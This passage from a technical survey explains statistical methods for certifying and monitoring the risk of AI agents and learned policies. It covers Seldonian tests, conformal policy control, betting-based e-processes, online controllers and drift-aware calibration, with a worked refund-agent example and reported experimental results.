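Here a(D) is the policy that algorithm a returns from data D, and g_i measures one kind of undesirable behaviour. Setting g_i to a risk minus its limit α_i gives the guarantees the refund shop wants.

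Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, set out the usual design:

1. **Partition.** Split the data into two parts.
2. **Candidate selection.** Use one part to train and choose a single candidate, preferably one that seems likely to pass the test.
3. **Safety test.** Use the other part to compute an upper confidence bound on each g_i. Return the candidate if every bound is at most zero. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

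The test amounts to LTT with one setting on held-out data, so the developer can compare any number of policies without correcting for candidate selection. "No Solution Found" counts as safe by definition, and the developer then usually keeps the existing policy.

With several constraints, the safety test gives a stronger joint guarantee than the definition requires. The candidate policy must pass the test for every constraint, so the chance of returning a policy that breaks any limit is at most the largest δ_i, as in LTT, rather than the sum of the δ_i.

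Thomas and colleagues applied the idea to insulin doses in a detailed simulator of type 1 diabetes. Each data point was one day under the patient's current treatment policy. The constraint required that, with high probability, the new policy not make dangerously low blood sugar more common than it was under the current one. A standard learning algorithm often returned policies that made it more common, although its objective penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian version never did so in 200 trials, which gives a 95% upper bound of 1.5% on its failure rate. It could find safe improvements with three to six months of data.

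The bound used in the safety test determines whether such a guarantee is valid at any sample size. Hoeffding's inequality would make it valid, but both papers use Student's t-test, which is exact only for normally distributed averages.

### The safety test for language models

Chittepu and colleagues used the framework in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's preferences between answers. One learned model scored helpfulness and another scored harm. During candidate selection, the algorithm maximized helpfulness while keeping the average harm score, plus a safety margin, below a limit. The safety test then computed a t-test bound on the average harm score for held-out prompts.

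This test needs no weights because the candidate writes new answers to the held-out prompts and the harm model scores them automatically. Fresh runs are easy to collect when each run is a single answer with no effect on the outside world.

To check the guarantee directly, Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials with δ = 0.1 and a model of 1.5 billion parameters. No trial returned a policy whose average harm score exceeded the limit. This result is consistent with δ, but it is weak evidence for the test because every candidate passed, and 30 trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate. In another experiment, they tried five progressively stricter limits. Their method met all five, while an earlier method without a safety test missed the two strictest. They ran this comparison only once.

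The only certified constraint limits the average score from a learned model. If 90% of answers score −2 and 10% score +10, the average is −0.8, which meets a limit of zero even though the model scores one answer in ten as clearly harmful. To limit the share of harmful answers, the developer would have to use a loss of 1 for each harmful answer and 0 for the rest.

### Conformal Policy Control, step by step

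A Seldonian test either accepts the candidate or rejects it. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, instead look for a compromise between a trusted policy and an untested one. The method starts with a safe policy π₀, whose risk the user takes to be at most α, and an optimized policy π₁, which may be unsafe. A number β limits how far the deployed policy may depart from π₀:

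π_β(a | x) is proportional to min( π₁(a | x), β π₀(a | x) ).

The method takes the smaller of the two values for each action and rescales the results to add up to 1. A small β gives the safe policy and a large β gives the optimized one. An action that the safe policy never takes remains impossible at any β.

Suppose the refund agent can pay at once, ask for proof or hand the request to staff. For every request, the safe policy takes these actions with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%, and the optimized policy with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The shop has 1,000 records from the safe policy. Of these, 10 of the 100 immediate payments were unsafe, 3 of the 300 requests for proof were unsafe, and none of the 600 handovers were.

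For each β, the shop gives every record the weight w_i = π_β(a_i | x_i)/π₀(a_i | x_i) and calculates

( w₁ℓ₁ + … + w_nℓ_n + w_max ) / ( w₁ + … + w_n + w_max ),

where w_max is the largest weight the next action could have. As in ordinary conformal risk control (CRC), the next loss counts as 1.

| β | Pays at once | Asks for proof | Hands to staff | Adjusted unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 (safe policy) | 10% | 30% | 60% | 1.4% |
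| 1 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 17% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 43% | 43% | 14% | 5.1% |
| 6 (optimized policy) | 60% | 30% | 10% | 6.9% |

The search starts at the safe end and stops at the first β whose risk exceeds the limit. With a 5% limit, it stops at β = 3, so the shop deploys β = 2. The direction matters because the risk may not rise steadily with β. Even if β = 6 had a low estimated risk, the search would not skip β = 3 to reach it.

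To choose an action, the system can draw one from the optimized policy and accept it with probability min(1, βπ₀/π₁), redrawing until it accepts one. With β = 2, it always accepts a handover or a request for proof, and accepts an immediate payment one time in three. It must finish this procedure before it carries out any action.

### How strong the guarantee is

The theorem of Prinster and colleagues doesn't promise an expected loss of at most α. For losses between 0 and 1, the bound is

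α + max(α, 1 − α) × ε,

where ε is the average relative change in the chosen β when one record is swapped for another. If a swap moves β from 2 to 3 in 1% of cases and otherwise changes nothing, ε is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, and a 5% limit becomes a bound of about 5.5%. The true ε is unknown, so the user needs a bound on it to know how much to lower α.

The extra term replaces the monotonicity assumption in ordinary CRC. The related result for non-monotone losses needs the loss to change smoothly with the setting, and whether it does depends on the unknown environment. Here a recorded action's loss doesn't depend on β, so only the policy has to change smoothly with β, and the formula for π_β ensures that it does.

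The finite-sample theorem also requires exact weights. With one batch of records from π₀, the weights are the simple ratios above. After several rounds of updating, each policy depends on the data that earlier policies collected, and the exact weights involve every possible order of the records. Ten records can be ordered in 3.6 million ways. Prinster and colleagues therefore treat the past policies as a single mixture and estimate w_max from samples. Their theorem doesn't cover these approximations.

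Long runs are harder to control. The system can discard an answer before anyone sees it, but it can't discard a 20-step refund run after paying the money. It has to limit each action as it happens, and the ratios multiply across steps. At β = 2, the largest ratio for a single action in the example is 3.3. To keep the ratio for a whole 20-step run within 3.3, the agent could make each action at most about 1.06 times as likely as the safe policy does.

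### The policy control experiments

Prinster and colleagues ran three experiments in which the setting changed the policy.

| Task | What counted as a violation | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing training examples from three datasets | An example outside an artificial feasible region | 20% | Controlled at the limit, with falling prediction error |
| Designing sequences of 32 symbols | An infeasible sequence | Several | Controlled, compared with over 80% violations without control |
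| Searching a two-dimensional function | An infeasible point | 40% | Well below the limit, while the ordinary optimizer exceeded it |

Control sometimes improved performance. In sequence design, limits above 60% led to slightly better results than no limit, probably because the system wasted fewer trials on infeasible sequences. A limit that loose makes sense when a violation only wastes a trial, but not when it sends money to the wrong account. None of the tasks involved an agent taking a long series of irreversible actions.

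Another experiment filtered doubtful claims out of recorded medical answers, so it needed no policy weights. A version of the method for ordinary thresholds kept the average share of false claims at or below every limit tested and retained at least as many true claims as LTT did.

### Seeking high probability for each deployment

A guarantee on average risk still allows the risk of a single deployment to be well above the limit. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) therefore aim for a guarantee that, in each round, the deployed policy's risk exceeds α with probability at most δ.

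LTT doesn't apply directly to records pooled from several rounds. If the shop trains its June agent on May's runs, the actions in June depend on what happened in May, so the records aren't independent. Given the past, the runs within one round are still independent, so the shop could apply weighted LTT to the latest round's held-out runs alone. But it would lose the earlier data, which matters when rounds are small. In one of Guo and colleagues' experiments, each round added only ten calibration cases.

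Their method uses all rounds:

1. For each candidate policy, estimate the risk as a weighted average of the past losses and one worst-case loss for the next run. The weights come from a table of how probable each recorded action is under each policy. An algorithm rescales the table until every row and column adds up to 1, which approximates the sum over all orders.
2. Multiply each record's contribution to the estimation error by a random draw from a bell curve, add up the results, and note the largest total across all candidates. Repeat this many times and take the 1 − δ quantile as a safety margin.
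3. Keep the candidates whose estimated risk plus this margin is at most α, and deploy any one of them. If none qualifies, use the safe policy.

The guarantee would be exact if the margin were the true quantile of the largest estimation error, but the simulated margin becomes correct only as the number of rounds goes to infinity. The proof also assumes that the family of candidates is fixed and finite, that every action has positive probability, and that past policies stabilize over time.

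The formula can certify an agent too early when δ is small. Suppose there is one candidate, the policy never changes and no run has failed. At δ = 0.01, the formula certifies a 5% limit after 66 runs, while the exact test needs 90. An agent whose risk is just above the limit completes 66 runs without failure about 3.4% of the time, more than three times the permitted 1%. At δ = 0.1, both methods happen to need 45 runs.

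Guo and colleagues tested their method on breast cancer diagnosis, stock selection and multiple-choice safety questions, with risk limits of 4%, 10% and 10%. They report that it met its high-probability target on all three and had the lowest risk of the methods compared. The safety questions used a fixed series of model versions, so that test had no feedback from data to policy. All three tasks involved single decisions. On recorded medical answers with δ = 0.2, both their method and LTT met the limit often enough, but LTT was much more cautious. The average-based method of Prinster and colleagues did not meet the limit often enough, but it offers no such guarantee.

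### Learning whom to treat

*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) presents a method for learning a policy that decides whether to treat a person. The paper counts a person as harmed if treatment leads to a bad outcome and no treatment would have led to a good one. The method limits the probability that the next person is both treated and harmed. Maximizing the average outcome would not limit this probability, because a treatment that helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount has a positive average effect.

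No record shows both outcomes for the same person. Suppose the shop randomly assigns requests to the agent or to staff, and the agent resolves 90% of its requests while staff resolve 95% of theirs. The share of requests that the agent fails but staff would have resolved could be from 5% to 10%, depending on how the failures overlap. Jin and Egami use observable stand-ins for harm to calculate a p-value for each new person, and treat the person only if the p-value is at most α.

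In randomized experiments, this guarantee holds at any sample size, no matter how poor the outcome model is. In observational data, where the chance of treatment is unknown, it holds only asymptotically, and only if the researcher consistently estimates either the treatment probabilities or the outcome model. Like the rate of accepted failures, the harm rate is a fraction of everyone, including people the policy doesn't treat, so a policy that treats 10% of people may harm half of those it treats and still meet a 5% limit.

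### Finite samples and several risks

| Method | Type of guarantee | Valid at any sample size? | Several risks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seldonian algorithms (Thomas and colleagues) | High probability | Yes with a finite-sample bound, approximately with a t-test | Yes |
| Seldonian human feedback (Chittepu and colleagues) | High probability | Approximately, with the t-test used | One in the experiments |
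| Off-policy prediction (Kuipers and colleagues) | Average coverage | With exact weights and the true maximum weight | No, it predicts paths |
| Policy control (Prinster and colleagues) | Average, α plus a stability term | With exact weights | One |
| Online policy learning (Guo and colleagues) | High probability | No, asymptotic | One |
| Treatment decisions (Jin and Egami) | Average | In randomized experiments | One |

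For a single update from a known safe policy, the shop can combine the formula for π_β with weighted LTT to get a finite-sample, high-probability guarantee on several risks. It tests β = 1/6, 1, 2 and so on in order. In the refund example, the safe policy easily passes the test for the 5% limit on unsafe actions at δ = 0.1. At β = 1, the largest weight is 2 and the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value is below 0.03, so it passes too. At β = 2, the p-value is about 0.64 and testing stops. The shop would deploy β = 1 and pay at once in 20% of cases, compared with 33% under the average guarantee.

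The same weights apply to all three risks, as they do when the mix of requests changes, so the shop can test unsafe actions, task failures and costs jointly.

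## Can a guarantee hold while runs arrive one at a time?

Most of the tests so far require the shop to fix the number of runs in advance. But runs arrive day by day, and the shop will want to check the results as they come in and stop once they are good enough, which an ordinary p-value doesn't allow.

### Why repeated testing fails

Suppose the agent's true unsafe-action rate is just above the 5% limit. The shop recomputes the exact binomial p-value after every run and issues a certificate the first time the p-value is at most δ = 0.1. The agent can pass after 45 clean runs, after 77 runs with one unsafe, after 105 with two, and so on. Each test has an error rate of at most 10%, but the agent has about a 23% chance of passing at least one of them within 200 runs.

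If the shop continues, the error keeps growing, and Farzaneh and Simeone note that the probability of a false certificate tends to one. Strictly, this holds for an agent exactly at the limit, whose p-value will eventually fall below any cut-off.

Dividing δ equally among 200 planned tests would be valid, but the first certificate would then require 149 clean runs. The equal split is wasteful because the p-values after 100 and 101 runs are almost the same.

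### A bet against the hypothesis

An e-process avoids this problem by measuring evidence as winnings. *Conformal Calibration* (2025) compares it to roulette: a player who can make money on average has shown that the wheel isn't fair. Here the player starts with wealth W₀ = 1 and bets against the hypothesis that the risk is above α. After run t, with loss ℓ_t, the wealth becomes

W_t = W_{t−1} × ( 1 + μ_t(α − ℓ_t) ).

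The number μ_t ≥ 0 is the size of the bet. The player may base it on earlier runs but must fix it before seeing ℓ_t. A loss below α increases the wealth and a loss above α reduces it. The worst loss, 1, multiplies the wealth by 1 − μ_t(1 − α), so μ_t can be at most 1/(1 − α) without risking negative wealth.

If the hypothesis is true, the risk R is above α. Whatever happened earlier, the expected value of the next factor is 1 + μ_t(α − R), which is at most 1. The expected wealth therefore never rises above its starting value of 1.

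Ville's inequality states that, in this case, the wealth reaches 1/δ at any time with probability at most δ. The proof takes three steps.

1. Suppose the player stops betting once the wealth reaches 1/δ. From then on μ_t is 0 and every factor is exactly 1, so the expected wealth after n runs is still at most 1.
2. The wealth is never negative, and it is at least 1/δ whenever the player has stopped. The expected wealth is therefore at least (1/δ) × P(the player stops within n runs).
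3. Combining the two gives P(the player stops within n runs) ≤ δ. This holds for every n, so it also holds for the probability of ever stopping.

The shop can therefore check the wealth after every run and certify the agent as soon as the wealth reaches 1/δ, which is 10 for δ = 0.1. It can also extend the test as often as it likes. If it needs a p-value, it can use 1 divided by the highest wealth so far.

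### A short example

Suppose the shop expects a true unsafe-action rate of 2% and tests the 5% limit. The bet that makes the wealth grow fastest on average is μ = (0.05 − 0.02)/(0.05 × 0.95), or about 0.63. Each clean run then multiplies the wealth by 0.98/0.95 ≈ 1.032, and each unsafe run multiplies it by 0.02/0.05 = 0.4.

| Unsafe runs so far | Runs needed, one test of fixed size | Runs needed, betting with μ ≈ 0.63 |
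|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 75 |
| 1 | 77 | 105 |
| 2 | 105 | 136 |
| 5 | 184 | 227 |

The test needs the extra runs because its guarantee must hold whenever we look at the results, which lets us stop early or carry on. If the true rate is 2%, the wealth always reaches 10 eventually, after about 190 runs on average. A fixed test needs about 234 runs to pass the same agent 90% of the time.

The largest possible bet, μ = 1/0.95, would bring the wealth to 10 after only 45 clean runs, but a single unsafe run would reduce it to zero permanently. Even μ = 1 is too large for an agent with a 2% rate of unsafe runs. The agent is well within the limit, yet the wealth shrinks in the long run. A poorly chosen bet doesn't weaken the guarantee against false certificates, but it can keep a safe agent from being certified. Farzaneh and Simeone describe methods that set each bet from the losses so far. The shop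 can also split its starting wealth among several values of μ and add up the results, since an average of e-processes is also an e-process.

### Adaptive Learn-then-Test

Zecchin, Park and Simeone (2024), in *Adaptive Learn-then-Test*, use this idea to search many settings. Each setting has its own wealth, starting at 1, and testing proceeds in rounds:

1. Choose which settings to try next, using the wealth of every setting so far.
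2. Run them on new data and update their wealth. The wealth of the other settings stays the same.
3. Apply a correction for multiple testing. With Bonferroni over N settings, a setting passes when its wealth reaches N/δ.
4. Stop when enough settings have passed or the budget runs out.

By Ville's inequality, a bad setting's wealth reaches N/δ with probability at most δ/N, no matter how the user chose what to test, so the family-wise error rate is at most δ. The rule for step 1 usually picks the uncertified setting with the most wealth, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random, so that an unlucky start doesn't exclude a good setting.

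This helps most when each setting needs its own runs, as with the 100 settings that needed at least 13,500 runs in a fixed batch. With μ ≈ 0.63, the shop could certify one of them after 223 clean runs and stop, having barely tested the others. It reduces the number of runs less for thresholds that only filter requests.

The developer may also read the failed runs and write a better prompt, as long as the new version starts with wealth 1 and is tested only on later runs. To keep the total error level across all versions within δ, the shop can give the first version δ/2, the next δ/4 and so on.

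A user can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of bad settings among those certified. The rule certifies the k settings with the most wealth, where k is the largest number for which each of those settings has wealth of at least N/(kδ). It certifies more settings than a family-wise test but is a poor fit for a user who will deploy only one of them. A method that always certifies nine good settings and one bad one has a false discovery rate of 10%, but if the bad setting is the cheapest, a user who picks the cheapest certified setting will deploy the bad one every time.

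### Reported savings in trials

Zecchin and colleagues tested 20 control policies for a simulated running robot. They required a minimum average reward, set δ = 0.1 and ran 5,000 trials in all. Under family-wise control, the share of acceptable policies that received a certificate rose from 32% to 85% as the choice of policies relied more on accumulated wealth. In a test of prompts for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a 20% error limit, the adaptive search with ε = 0.25 found half of the acceptable prompts within 1,000 trials, while random choice found fewer than 10%.

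Farzaneh and Simeone repeated the comparison on 20 settings of a simulated wireless scheduler, with a limit on the average delay of priority data. After about 335 trials, the adaptive search had certified half as many acceptable settings as ordinary Learn-then-Test (LTT) did after 2,000. With false discovery control, this took about 150 trials.

These savings probably overstate the advantage over a well-designed fixed test, because the LTT baseline of Zecchin and colleagues computed its p-values from the same wealth processes and chose settings at random. The exact binomial test needs fewer runs, as the table above shows, and a good testing order would also help.

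### Several limits at once

For a joint limit, the shop keeps a separate wealth for each risk and updates all of them after every run. A setting passes once all its wealths have reached the cut-off, even if at different times. As with the largest p-value in ordinary LTT, a setting that breaks a limit can pass only if the wealth for that limit wrongly reaches the cut-off, so the shop need not correct for the number of risks.

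Wealths can be averaged only when they come from bets against the same hypothesis, so the wealths of different risks must not be averaged. A wealth of 500 for task failures and 2 for unsafe actions would average 251, although the evidence on unsafe actions is weak.

The risk that takes longest to pass its limit determines the length of the test. With one setting and the best bet for each risk, an agent with a 12% failure rate passes the 20% limit after about 100 runs on average. If its unsafe-action rate is 3%, it takes about 470 runs to pass the 5% limit. Farzaneh and Simeone leave adaptive testing with several objectives as an extension, so the savings they report are for a single risk.

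### A threshold that improves as data arrive

The shop may prefer to deploy early with a cautious threshold and relax it as calibration runs accumulate. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* makes a promise about the whole series of thresholds:

P( R(λ̂_n) ≤ α for every n ) ≥ 1 − δ.

For a monotone loss, the method picks the least cautious threshold whose average loss on the first n runs is at most α − γ_n. The margin γ_n has to work at only one place on the scale, the point where the true risk crosses α. For losses between 0 and 1 and a limit of at most one half, the margin is

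γ_n = 1.44 √( α(1 − α)h_n / n ), with h_n = 2 ln( log₂(n/m) + 1 ) + ln( π²/(6δ) ).

Here m is the first sample size at which the margin is at most α. For smaller samples, the method uses the most cautious threshold. The table compares the three kinds of guarantee for a 5% limit, with δ = 0.1 where it applies.

| Guarantee | Fewest clean runs | Unsafe runs allowed in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| On average (conformal risk control) | 19 | 49 |
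| High probability at one sample size | 45 | 40 |
| High probability at every sample size | 111 | 26 |

Some extra margin is unavoidable. For a loss of 0 or 1 and a risk that changes continuously with the threshold, the paper proves that any margin fixed in advance that shrinks faster than √(ln ln n / n) fails at some sample size with probability one. At practical sample sizes, betting at each threshold with μ ≈ 0.63 is less demanding than this particular formula. It gives the same protection, starts at 75 clean runs and allows 30 unsafe runs in 1,000. The formula, however, needs no guess about the true rate and shows how quickly the risk can approach the limit.

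Khosravi and Huo use betting at each of 15 confidence thresholds to decide when their hospital assistant may release an answer. Confidence is the share of five sampled answers that agree, recalibrated on separate data. At each threshold, the wealth changes only on questions where the assistant would act, so the test concerns the error rate among released answers rather than among all questions. The wealth restarts at 1 in each new epoch, so old successes don't count as evidence about a new period. Each restart adds another chance of a false certificate, so an error level for the whole deployment would have to be divided among the epochs.

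### An alarm after deployment

A certificate based on wealth refutes only the claim that the risk was above α on every run so far. If the agent did well in spring and gets worse in autumn, the wealth it reached in spring proves nothing about autumn. To detect the change, the shop can reverse the bet:

W_t = W_{t−1} × ( 1 + μ_t(ℓ_t − α) ), with μ_t between 0 and 1/α.

The hypothesis is now that the risk is at most α on every run. If this is true, Ville's inequality limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to at most δ. The proof requires only that the expected loss on each run, given everything before it, is at most α, so the runs need not be independent.

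Suppose the shop wants to detect a rise to 15% and allows a 1% chance of a false alarm. The best bet triples the wealth after an unsafe run and multiplies it by 0.85/0.95 ≈ 0.89 after a clean one. If the rate is 15% from the start, the wealth reaches 100 after about 66 runs. Detecting a rise to 7% takes about 1,220 runs on average, even with the best bet for that rate, and about 86 of those runs will be unsafe.

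A long good period delays the alarm further. After 500 runs with a 2% rate, the wealth in the first example has typically fallen so low that it takes about 620 bad runs to return to 1. The shop can avoid this by starting a new bet each month, but then the 1% chance of a false alarm applies to each month rather than to the whole deployment.

The alarm may stay silent only because there is too little evidence, so its silence doesn't certify anything. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) instead computes an upper bound on the current risk in a window of recent cases. It labels cases drawn at random from the window and bounds the error rate among accepted cases by a ratio of two bounds, like the earlier bound for requests that the agent handles itself. This suits a shop whose staff can review only a sample of the agent's runs.

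### Controllers that react to every loss

Online controllers give up the statement about the true risk and need no assumption about the data at all. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, adjust a setting after each loss. If a higher λ means more caution, their rule is

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − α),

where η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.05, an unsafe run raises the refund agent's threshold by 0.0475 and a clean run lowers it by 0.0025, so 19 clean runs cancel one unsafe run.

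Adding up the updates over T runs and rearranging gives

average loss = α + (λ_{T+1} − λ₁)/(ηT).

This is an identity, whatever the customers do. All that remains is to show that λ can't grow forever. If every threshold above λ_safe has a loss of at most α, then λ falls or stays the same whenever it is above λ_safe, so it never exceeds λ_safe + η. The average loss is therefore at most

α + ( (λ_safe − λ₁)/η + 1 )/T.

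Lekeufack and colleagues also cover systems that need K steps to become safe, such as a robot that can't change course immediately. For these systems, K replaces the 1 in the formula.

For the refund agent, any threshold above 1 sends every request to staff. With a starting threshold of λ₁ = 0.5, the bound after T runs is 5% + 11/T, which is 16% after 100 runs and 6.1% after 1,000. The bound holds even if fraudsters adapt to the agent or the provider replaces the model.

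The bound allows long stretches of wrong payments. After 1,000 clean runs, λ has fallen from 0.5 to −2, and the agent could then make 64 wrong payments in a row before the controller hands everything to staff. The error rate over all 1,064 runs would still be 6%. Keeping λ at or above zero doesn't weaken the bound and reduces the worst stretch to 22.

The choice of loss also matters. In a simulation with recorded pedestrian movements, Lekeufack and colleagues controlled a robot's average distance from the nearest person. The robot reached its goal faster than with an earlier conformal method, but it collided with people when the step size was too low. An average distance of two metres doesn't rule out a collision, because long periods farther away can offset a brief contact.

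The controller also needs prompt feedback. If customers report wrong payments after 30 days and the agent handles 100 requests a day, it will have handled about 3,000 more requests before the first report can raise the threshold. Conflicting risks also cause a problem, because the proof requires one end of the threshold scale to be safe. For the refund agent, the end that is safe for wrong payments exceeds the cost limit.

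### Adaptive safety filters

A safety filter lets a task policy control a machine until its next action looks too dangerous, then switches to a backup policy. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) adjust the switching rule in response to prediction errors. A learned function predicts how safe each action is. After the action, the filter compares this prediction with an updated value based on what happened next. It bases a safety margin on past overestimates of safety and widens the margin when new errors exceed it too often.

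In the long run, the error exceeds the margin on at most a chosen share α of steps. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. Because the updated value still comes from the learned function, the guarantee doesn't directly limit collisions or certify the backup policy. In tests on a simulated car and a second navigation task, the filter led to fewer safety violations than a fixed switching threshold, especially in conditions unlike the training data.

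The theorem limits the error rate across all steps. The paper also applies that limit to the steps taken by the task policy alone, which doesn't follow because the error rate in that smaller group can be higher, as it can among accepted runs.

### When harm can't be undone

A guarantee on the long-run average permits a wrong payment today if enough clean runs follow. This may be reasonable when the shop can recover the money, but not when an action deletes a customer's only records or injures someone. A controller becomes more cautious only after a loss. The alarm has the same weakness, because its wealth can't rise until something goes wrong. In the example designed for a 15% rate, the alarm triggers only after at least five unsafe runs.

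The shop can obtain a certificate before any harm occurs if it collects the runs in a test copy of its systems. It can then use a controller only to add caution. For example, if it has certified a threshold of 0.80 for unsafe actions, the controller may raise the threshold but never set it below 0.80. Because the unsafe-action loss is monotone, the risk stays within the certified limit at every threshold the controller can choose, as long as the distribution of runs stays the same. If the distribution changes, the long-run bound still applies, and with immediate feedback the agent can make at most five wrong payments in a row before every request goes to staff. The extra caution may break the cost limit, so the shop would have to monitor cost separately. For actions where even one failure is unacceptable, the agent needs a check that blocks the action before it happens.

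## What do experiments show when conditions change?

A certificate stops applying once the distribution of runs changes, but the agent may still stay within its limits. Researchers have measured what happens when retrieval and tools get worse, when the problems change, and when an old judge evaluates a new version of an agent. Each result should be read together with the refusal rate.

### When retrieval and tools get worse

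Opoku and Banahene designed ToolChain-CRC for agents that look up documents and call tools. Each step gets a grade from a later check and a risk score between 0 and 1 that the system can compute while the agent works. One example of a risk score is one minus the system's confidence that a retrieved passage supports the question.

The method combines these scores with the same formula as the grades. If the scores for the retrieval, the tool call and the final answer are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, the run score is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.316. The system accepts the run if this score is at most λ. Otherwise it intervenes by abstaining, retrieving again, calling a safer tool or asking a person. Conformal risk control (CRC) sets λ to the largest value that satisfies its usual inequality for accepted failures.

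To adapt to a shift, the method describes each run by a list of features z, such as its request, evidence and tool calls. It gives calibration run i a weight proportional to

exp( −d(z_i, z)/h ),

where d is the distance from the current run and h controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.

These weights measure similarity, not likelihood ratios, so they generally don't turn the calibration distribution into the deployment distribution. Suppose an unreliable tool appears in 10% of calibration runs and 50% of deployment runs, and the distance is 0 between runs of the same type and 1 between runs of different types. With h = 1, the tool appears in 23% of the weighted calibration sample when the current run uses it and in 4% when it doesn't. The average over deployment runs is 14%, far from 50%. With 1,000 calibration runs, the effective sample size is 838 when the current run uses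 the tool, so a large effective sample size doesn't show that the weights have corrected the shift. With h = 0.2, the tool's share for such a run rises from 23% to 94%, but the effective sample size drops to 112.

The guarantee under drift therefore has an extra term for the remaining mismatch. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk is at most

α + L × W₁,

provided that the weighted calibration risk is at most α − √(ln(m/δ)/(2n_eff)), where m is the number of thresholds. W₁, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance in feature space that probability must move to turn the weighted calibration distribution into the current one. L is the most that the risk can change per unit of that distance.

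The theorem assumes such an L exists. If a tool breaks in a way that leaves the features unchanged, W₁ is zero but the risk rises, and no value of L makes the bound true. Opoku and Banahene estimate L from a high percentile of the slopes in the calibration data. This leaves out the steepest slopes and can't reflect failures that haven't happened yet. They also replace W₁ with the distance between average features, which is never larger than W₁ and can be zero for two very different distributions. They call the result a reporting tool and do not claim exact control after a shift.

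In one audit, the extra margin had a median of 0.675 after the shift. Adding this to the 8% limit gives a bound of about 75%. The measured rate of accepted failures was 0.3%, but the system intervened on 97.7% of runs, so the rate could not have exceeded 2.3%.

### Did the drift correction help?

Each ToolChain-CRC test below set the limit on accepted failures at 8% of all runs. The first two are simulations in which retrieval and tools become less reliable partway through. The next two use SQuAD, a public set of questions about short passages, and make the right passage harder to find. In the live test, an agent retrieved SQuAD passages and sometimes called a counting tool, but did not call a language-model service.

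| Test | Final answer only, fixed cutoff | Whole run, fixed cutoff | Whole run, ToolChain-CRC | ToolChain-CRC's intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tool chain | 10.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 68% |
| Simulated retrieval and tools | 10.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 85% |
| SQuAD retrieval | 31.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69% |
| SQuAD question answering | 12.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 58% |
| Live agent | 35.5% | 22.9% | 5.5% | 86% |

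The first two intervention rates include the period before the shift. In repeated runs of the two simulations with 20 random seeds, accepted failures averaged 11.0% and 10.2%, respectively, for the final-answer rule, 2.4% and 0.6% for the fixed run-level cutoff, and 1.9% and 0.5% for ToolChain-CRC.

When only the final answer was scored, accepted failures exceeded the limit in all five tests. Scoring the whole run with a fixed cutoff kept them within the limit in four of the five, even without a correction for the shift. A likely reason is that worse retrieval raises the run score, so the old cutoff stops more runs. The live test is the only one in which the correction brought accepted failures back within the limit. That test also shows that scoring more steps doesn't always help, because a rule that used only the prompt and retrieval had 14.5% accepted failures, compared with 22.9% for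 the fixed run-level rule.

With similarity weights, ToolChain-CRC accepted only 13.6% of the shifted tasks in the live test, and about 40% of those failed. These accepted failures made up 5.5% of all the shifted tasks. Accepting the same number of tasks at random would have raised that share to at least 12%, because retrieval failed in 91% of the tasks. But the test can't show whether the weights were responsible for the improvement or whether any stricter cutoff would have done as well.

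The method also includes an e-process alarm, like the one described earlier, that can stop a run early. Opoku and Banahene don't report how often or how soon it went off. With an 8% limit and step losses of 0 or 1, one failed step can multiply the evidence by at most 1/0.08 = 12.5. At δ = 0.05 the alarm requires a factor of 20, so at least two steps must fail before it goes off. The alarm also requires each loss to be available immediately. If it uses the risk scores instead, its guarantee applies to the scores and not to the failures.

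### When the problems change

The live test changed the tasks and the retrieval at the same time. In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, Chen and Li (2026) separated whether a model can still solve problems of a new kind from whether its old cutoff still works on them.

One experiment trained two language models, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, to solve mathematics problems within a fixed number of tokens. Training rewarded correct answers and did not penalize wrong ones. Each model was then frozen, and conformal risk control (CRC) was used to decide which answers to submit. A single attempt, or rollout, provides both the answer and its uncertainty score. The score is the average surprise of the most surprising 10% of tokens in the written answer, where a token's surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Wrong submissions were limited to 6.5% of all problems.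 To meet this limit, CRC allows at most 18 wrong submissions among 300 calibration problems.

Training on 400 problems from a collection called DAPO improved the models' ability to solve new problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad questions. The smaller model's share of correct answers on Omni-MATH rose by 15.0 percentage points with about 4,000 tokens and by 16.2 with about 8,000. The larger model gained 6.7 and 7.8 points, respectively.

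The cutoff did not transfer, as the smaller model's results show.

| Problems and cutoff | Token limit | Correct | Wrong | No answer submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, DAPO cutoff | 4,000 | 47.9% | 5.0% | 47.1% |
| Omni-MATH, DAPO cutoff | 4,000 | 25.3% | 9.8% | 64.9% |
| Omni-MATH, new cutoff | 4,000 | 17.8% | 3.7% | 78.5% |
| DAPO, DAPO cutoff | 8,000 | 57.6% | 6.3% | 36.1% |
| Omni-MATH, DAPO cutoff | 8,000 | 30.5% | 12.8% | 56.7% |
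| Omni-MATH, new cutoff | 8,000 | 24.3% | 5.8% | 69.9% |

On DAPO, the smaller model made so few mistakes that the CRC cutoff allowed every valid answer. The same cutoff removed no valid answers on Omni-MATH, where mistakes were more common, so the risk exceeded its limit. With 300 test problems, the excess is about two standard errors at the lower token limit and more than three at the higher one.

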